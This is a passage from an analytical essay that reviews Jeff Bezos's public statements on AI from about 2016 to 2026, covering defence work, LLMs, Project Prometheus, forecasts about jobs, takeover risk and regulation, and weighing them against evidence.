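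Supporting the Pentagon is consistent with calling for a treaty. A treaty binds every country that signs it, while a company that refuses defence work restrains only its own side. Many people have favoured both a strong army and a ban on poison gas. Renting computers to the Defense Department is also very different from building a drone that picks its own targets.

Some tension remains. A cloud provider has little control over what its customer runs, and a Pentagon official had told potential JEDI bidders in March that the programme was about making the armed forces more lethal. Google had published a rule against building weapons. In July, Musk and many AI researchers had pledged never to help make autonomous weapons, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. In his reported remarks from that autumn, Bezos named no kind of military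 work that Amazon would refuse.

The American government also resisted a binding treaty at the United Nations. Few private citizens were better placed than Bezos to argue with the government about this. In September, a retired general interviewed him on stage for 50 minutes in front of an Air Force audience. The general didn't ask about autonomous weapons, and Bezos never brings them up in GeekWire's transcript.

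## 2023 to 2026: what he has said since large language models

Lex Fridman interviewed Bezos on his podcast in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release and after Bezos had handed the running of Amazon to Andy Jassy. Bezos said that to deny that LLMs were powerful was to "bury your head in the sand" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*).

Bezos said that LLMs are closer to discoveries than inventions. He illustrated the difference with the telescope, which was an invention, and the moons of Jupiter, which were a discovery made with it. He also said that Boeing's engineers know how a 787 will behave because they designed it, whereas people were "constantly getting surprised" by what LLMs could do. This is a fair description, since engineers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

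In 2016 Bezos had conceded that brains were far more efficient than computers. He now gave figures, saying that a brain runs on about 20 watts while AI uses many kilowatts for equivalent tasks. He concluded that researchers still had tricks to learn, although making models bigger was also bringing "huge dividends". He said Alexa was "about to get a lot smarter", but Amazon did not announce the new version for another 14 months.

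On 4 December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Bezos at the DealBook Summit. The New York Times' *Jeff Bezos Talks Innovation, Progress and What's Next* (2024) presents the conversation as being about space and Donald Trump's coming second term, and quotes Bezos's hope that Trump would reduce regulation in general. His remarks on AI are available second-hand, from a podcast on Metacast whose host read out parts of the transcript. Bezos said that 95% of his work at Amazon was on AI. He called it a "horizontal enabling layer", as he had in 2017, and added that it was "most like electricity". He recalled a 300-year-old brewery in Luxembourg that had once built its own power station because there was no grid. He thought companies with their own data centres were in the same position until AWS offered them the equivalent of a grid.

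Before he called AI a "horizontal enabling layer", Bezos had used nearly the same words about the internet in a 2003 TED talk, where he also compared it to electricity. He was right, soon after the dot-com crash, that most of the internet's uses were still to come, which counts a little in favour of his judgement. But he has now described the internet, rented computing power and AI in the same terms, so the phrase is weak evidence of what AI in particular can do.

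### The bubble and Prometheus

On 3 October 2025 Bezos appeared at Italian Tech Week in Turin with John Elkann, the chairman of Ferrari and Stellantis. Elkann compared the excitement about AI with the dot-com boom and said his instincts were "of caution". According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Bezos agreed that this was "a kind of industrial bubble". He said investors were funding both good and bad ideas, and giving billions of dollars to teams of six people with no product.

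He thought society would gain anyway. Biotech investors lost money as a group in the 1990s, but patients still got the drugs. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable during the dot-com boom went bankrupt, but others used the cable. By contrast, he called a banking crisis like that of 2008 "just bad".

The argument is sensible, but it depends on what remains after a crash. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. The models, buildings and power supplies would keep more of their value. An industrial bubble can also turn into a financial one if companies build with borrowed money they cannot repay.

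Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Project Prometheus on 17 November, six weeks after the Turin talk. Bezos was co-chief executive of the AI company, which had no product and $6.2 billion in initial funding, partly from him. His co-founder was Vik Bajaj, a scientist who had worked at Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), Bezos says that he became a founding investor in late 2024, so he had been backing an AI startup for most of a year when he described the bubble.

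By June 2026 the company had raised $12 billion from investors including JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock and Bezos, at a valuation of $41 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Jeff Bezos says AI will bring ‘golden ages’ not mass job losses*. Bezos said it had about 150 employees, which puts the valuation at more than $270 million per employee.

Prometheus is trying to build what Bezos calls an "artificial general engineer", software that helps people design and manufacture physical objects. A new jet engine, he said, takes a thousand people more than ten years, and much of that time goes on building and testing prototypes. Prometheus has disclosed little about its methods, but engineers elsewhere already use a technique that illustrates the aim (the numbers are invented):

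1. Engineers simulate 5,000 designs for a turbine blade by solving equations for heat and stress. Each simulation takes eight hours.
2. They train a model on the results, so that it can predict from a blade's shape how hot the blade will get and where it will crack.
3. The model needs one second per shape, so the engineers can screen 100,000 new shapes in little more than a day.
4. They run the slow simulation on the best 20 and build one or two.

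Such a model is least reliable for shapes unlike its examples, which are often the ones an inventor most wants to try. Good examples are also hard to get. Bezos told CNBC that he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast, and that Prometheus had to create data LLMs had never seen. The Financial Times reported that he and Bajaj were raising up to $100 billion for a separate company to buy stakes in manufacturers, whose data Prometheus would use. LLMs weakened the data advantage he had claimed for big companies in 2016, but that advantage may hold up better in engineering, because few manufacturers post their test results online.

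### The interviews of 2026

Sorkin interviewed Bezos again on 20 May 2026, at Blue Origin's rocket factory in Florida. When Sorkin mentioned that some people were very fearful about AI, Bezos replied, "I think those people are dead wrong." In the transcript (CNBC, 2026), Sorkin spoke only of fear of AI in general and then changed the subject to Trump, but many outlets reported Bezos's reply as a remark about jobs.

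Bezos talked about jobs much later, when he predicted a labour shortage. He expected AI to make the economy so productive that food and housing would get cheaper and one person in many two-earner households would stop working. He also reused an example from 2018, when he had joked that society could create jobs by getting rid of bulldozers. This time he compared a software engineer to someone digging a basement with a shovel who is about to get a bulldozer and "should be so happy".

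In the new version, however, the digger is working on his own basement, so he gains from every hour the bulldozer saves. Most software engineers are more like a labourer who digs other people's basements for a daily wage and may lose that work to the bulldozer.

The announcement of Prometheus's funding on 11 June led to more interviews. Bezos told the Financial Times, the original source of the quotation, that "we're in the middle of multiple golden ages", naming AI, space and biotech. A photo caption in Newswav's *Jeff Bezos rejects fear that AI will take humans’ jobs* changed this to a "multitude of golden ages". He had already said much the same at DealBook and in Turin.

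On 17 June, at the VivaTech technology conference in Paris, he repeated the forecast of a labour shortage, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026). He was on stage with Dave Limp, the head of Blue Origin, who had explained Alexa's design to reporters in 2016. By October he was also predicting a three-day working week, Fore (2026) reported in Fortune. In November Murray-Sterzel (2026), in *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck*, contrasted his forecast with warnings from Bill Gates and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the transition would be harder.

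| Theme | 2016 to 2018 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of impact | "Probably hard to overstate" over 20 years | Higher quality and productivity at every company in the world |
| Golden age | AI on the edge of one, then in one | Several at once, including space, robotics and biotech |
| Enabling layer | Improves every business, government body and philanthropy | Same phrase, with electricity as the comparison |
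| Jobs | Very unlikely that AI will leave people without work | A labour shortage and a shorter working week |
| Takeover | "Overhyped" | A "valid debate" in 2023, but AI is likelier to save people |
| Weapons | "Extremely scary", and in need of a treaty | A danger in 2023, with no mention of a treaty |
| Regulation | Wanted for autonomous weapons | Not "too early", and aimed at applications |

### Takeover, weapons and regulation

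In 2018 Bezos gave two reasons for not worrying about an AI overlord: engineers could build only narrow AI, and a general AI would probably want to help. The first reason no longer holds. Bezos himself told CNBC in June 2026 that LLMs were very good at coding, mathematics and "a bunch of things like that".

Current systems also act on their own. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can take a request in plain English, write a program, run it and correct the errors they find. People still assign their tasks, and this is far from a takeover, but "only narrow AI" poorly describes what companies now build.

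By 2023, Bezos had changed his argument but kept its conclusion. He told Fridman that people have many ways to make themselves extinct and that AI might save them from some. This is a better argument than the one about instincts because it compares risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without AI there is a 10% chance of some other catastrophe this century, and that AI halves it. The total risk falls to about 8% if AI adds a 3% risk of its own, but rises to about 13% if AI adds 8%.

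The argument therefore depends on how dangerous AI itself is, and Bezos gave no estimate of that. His remark about discoveries makes the danger harder to estimate, since it is difficult to be confident about how a system will behave when it keeps surprising its makers. Even in the favourable case, cutting AI's own risk from 3% to 1% would be well worth the effort. He did say that a lot would have to happen before there was a general AI with agency, meaning the ability to pursue its own aims.

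In Turin he spoke of superintelligence as something that was coming. He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live happily alongside machines far cleverer than they are. He then asked whether life would still have meaning once computers could beat people at anything, and answered "100% yes". Neither interviewer asked about an AI takeover in his two CNBC interviews in 2026, and the transcripts contain nothing about one unless he meant "dead wrong" to cover it.

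In 2023 Bezos still warned that "even specialized AI could be very bad for humanity" if people used it to make very smart weapons. While discussing nuclear weapons, he added that humans were not mature enough to handle such technologies. Autonomous weapons do not come up in the later Turin transcript or in either of the later CNBC transcripts, although he told Sorkin that national defence was one of Blue Origin's businesses.

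He has said more about regulation. In June, David Faber of CNBC asked him about an essay in which Amodei had called for more government action. Bezos said he was glad there were rules to keep bridges standing and toxic drugs off the market, and he expected AI products to get similar rules at some point. But he said governments should regulate the "application level" and not "accidentally outlaw the knife". Under this approach, a regulator would check a program that reads X-rays as it checks other medical devices, but would not regulate the underlying model. This is consistent with the weapons treaty he wanted in 2018, which would also have regulated one application.

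The knife is a poor comparison for an LLM, though. A knife has few uses and does nothing by itself, while the same LLM can write a letter or help with a cyberattack. Some dangers are easier to reduce once, in the model, than separately in every product built on it. The drug rules Bezos praised require tests before a drug is sold, much like the government tests that some people want for powerful models before release.

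### The labour shortage and the evidence on jobs

The labour-shortage forecast is much stronger than what Bezos said in 2018. In the household version, a couple earn $50,000 each and spend all of it. If AI halves the price of what they buy and their wages stay the same, one salary buys what two did before, and one of them can stop working. If enough couples do the same, employers run short of staff.

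The condition about wages matters most. If AI can do the couple's work as well, and their pay also halves, both have to keep working. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption behind his 2018 argument, that people will remain better or cheaper than machines at plenty of paid work.

History also gives reason to doubt the household version. Between 1960 and 2000, output per hour in American business more than doubled, and the share of married women in the workforce rose from about a third to about 60%. Higher pay could have let couples work less, but it also gave them a reason to work more, and many wanted bigger houses. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Incomes grew roughly as he expected, but most full-time employees still work about 40 hours a week.

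At VivaTech, Bezos gave a different reason: people have "endless" things they want to do, and AI will remove the barriers. This fits history better, since new wants have repeatedly created new work. But if this reason is right, people will be busier, whereas the household version implies that many will stay at home.

Job cuts announced in 2026 gave the pessimists some support. Between January and May, employers announced 87,714 American job cuts that they blamed on AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in HCAMag's *Bezos says get ready for talent shortages, not mass AI layoffs*. Gioino (2026), in *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month, with the heaviest losses among entry-level and young workers.

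These numbers are small for an economy with about 160 million jobs. Goldman's estimate comes to about one job in 800 each year. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, because that sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by HCAMag, only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI.

There is also little sign of the labor shortage Bezos predicts. In a 2026 survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, 72% of employers had trouble filling jobs, but the figure was 75% in 2022 and has fallen every year since 2023. Employers found AI skills the hardest to hire, so the survey shows a shortage of people with particular skills rather than of workers in general.

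Bezos's view is better supported for some professions. He told Sorkin that people who expected AI to replace radiologists were wrong. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Software may turn out differently. Bezos said that an engineer's real job is to identify problems and that writing code is mere execution, but beginners have usually learned to identify problems by being paid to write code.

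Amodei's essay came out in the same week as the Prometheus interviews. HCAMag reported that he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", because AI broadly copies human thinking and may advance too fast for the economy to adapt. He proposed higher capital gains taxes to pay for a universal basic income. Gioino wrote that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had retreated from their earlier predictions before their companies' stock market listings. Even so, a decent possibility of lasting job loss is a serious warning. HCAMag wrote that Amodei and Bezos could not both be right, but they could be if many people lose their jobs in the next few years and new kinds of work appear later.

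Bezos's reply is mostly about the past. He says that the inventions of the plough (10,000 years ago in the Turin version, 6,000 in the June one) and the steam engine each made everyone wealthier. When Sorkin asked whether this time was different, Bezos said that it was "even better". But ploughs and steam engines mostly replaced muscle, and Amodei is concerned about a technology that replaces thought. Bezos came nearer to answering that concern when he said that humans would never run out of problems and would be good at working out what they want. That is surely true, but it doesn't mean that anyone will pay them for it.

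He was also vague about people who lose out. When Sorkin asked about the cost of the transition, Bezos turned to how AI could speed up building permits. When Faber asked whether people would share the rewards, he said that inventions "can't help but be shared that way", and gave penicillin and the iPhone as examples. Cheap inventions do spread, but they don't replace the wages people need to pay rent. Asked about a universal basic income, he suggested that the government stop taxing nurses who earn $75,000, which would help only nurses who have jobs.

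Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos sends a strong message to AI-worried US workers*. Bezos told Sorkin that this was "not because of AI". Jassy attributed the latest round to overhiring and the company's culture. But in June 2025 he had told staff that Amazon would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs" being done at the time, and more people doing others.

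Bezos gains if companies buy AI and governments regulate it lightly. He is Amazon's executive chairman, and the Miami Herald put the company's AI-related investment for 2026 at about $200 billion. Amazon is also a major backer of Anthropic, so he profits from Amodei's success while disputing his warnings. He sells Amazon shares to fund Prometheus, which aims to let manufacturers design products with far less engineering time. That gives it an obvious interest in calming fears about jobs. He was optimistic about employment years before he founded Prometheus, so the investment cannot be the source of his view, but it may partly explain why he now goes so much further.
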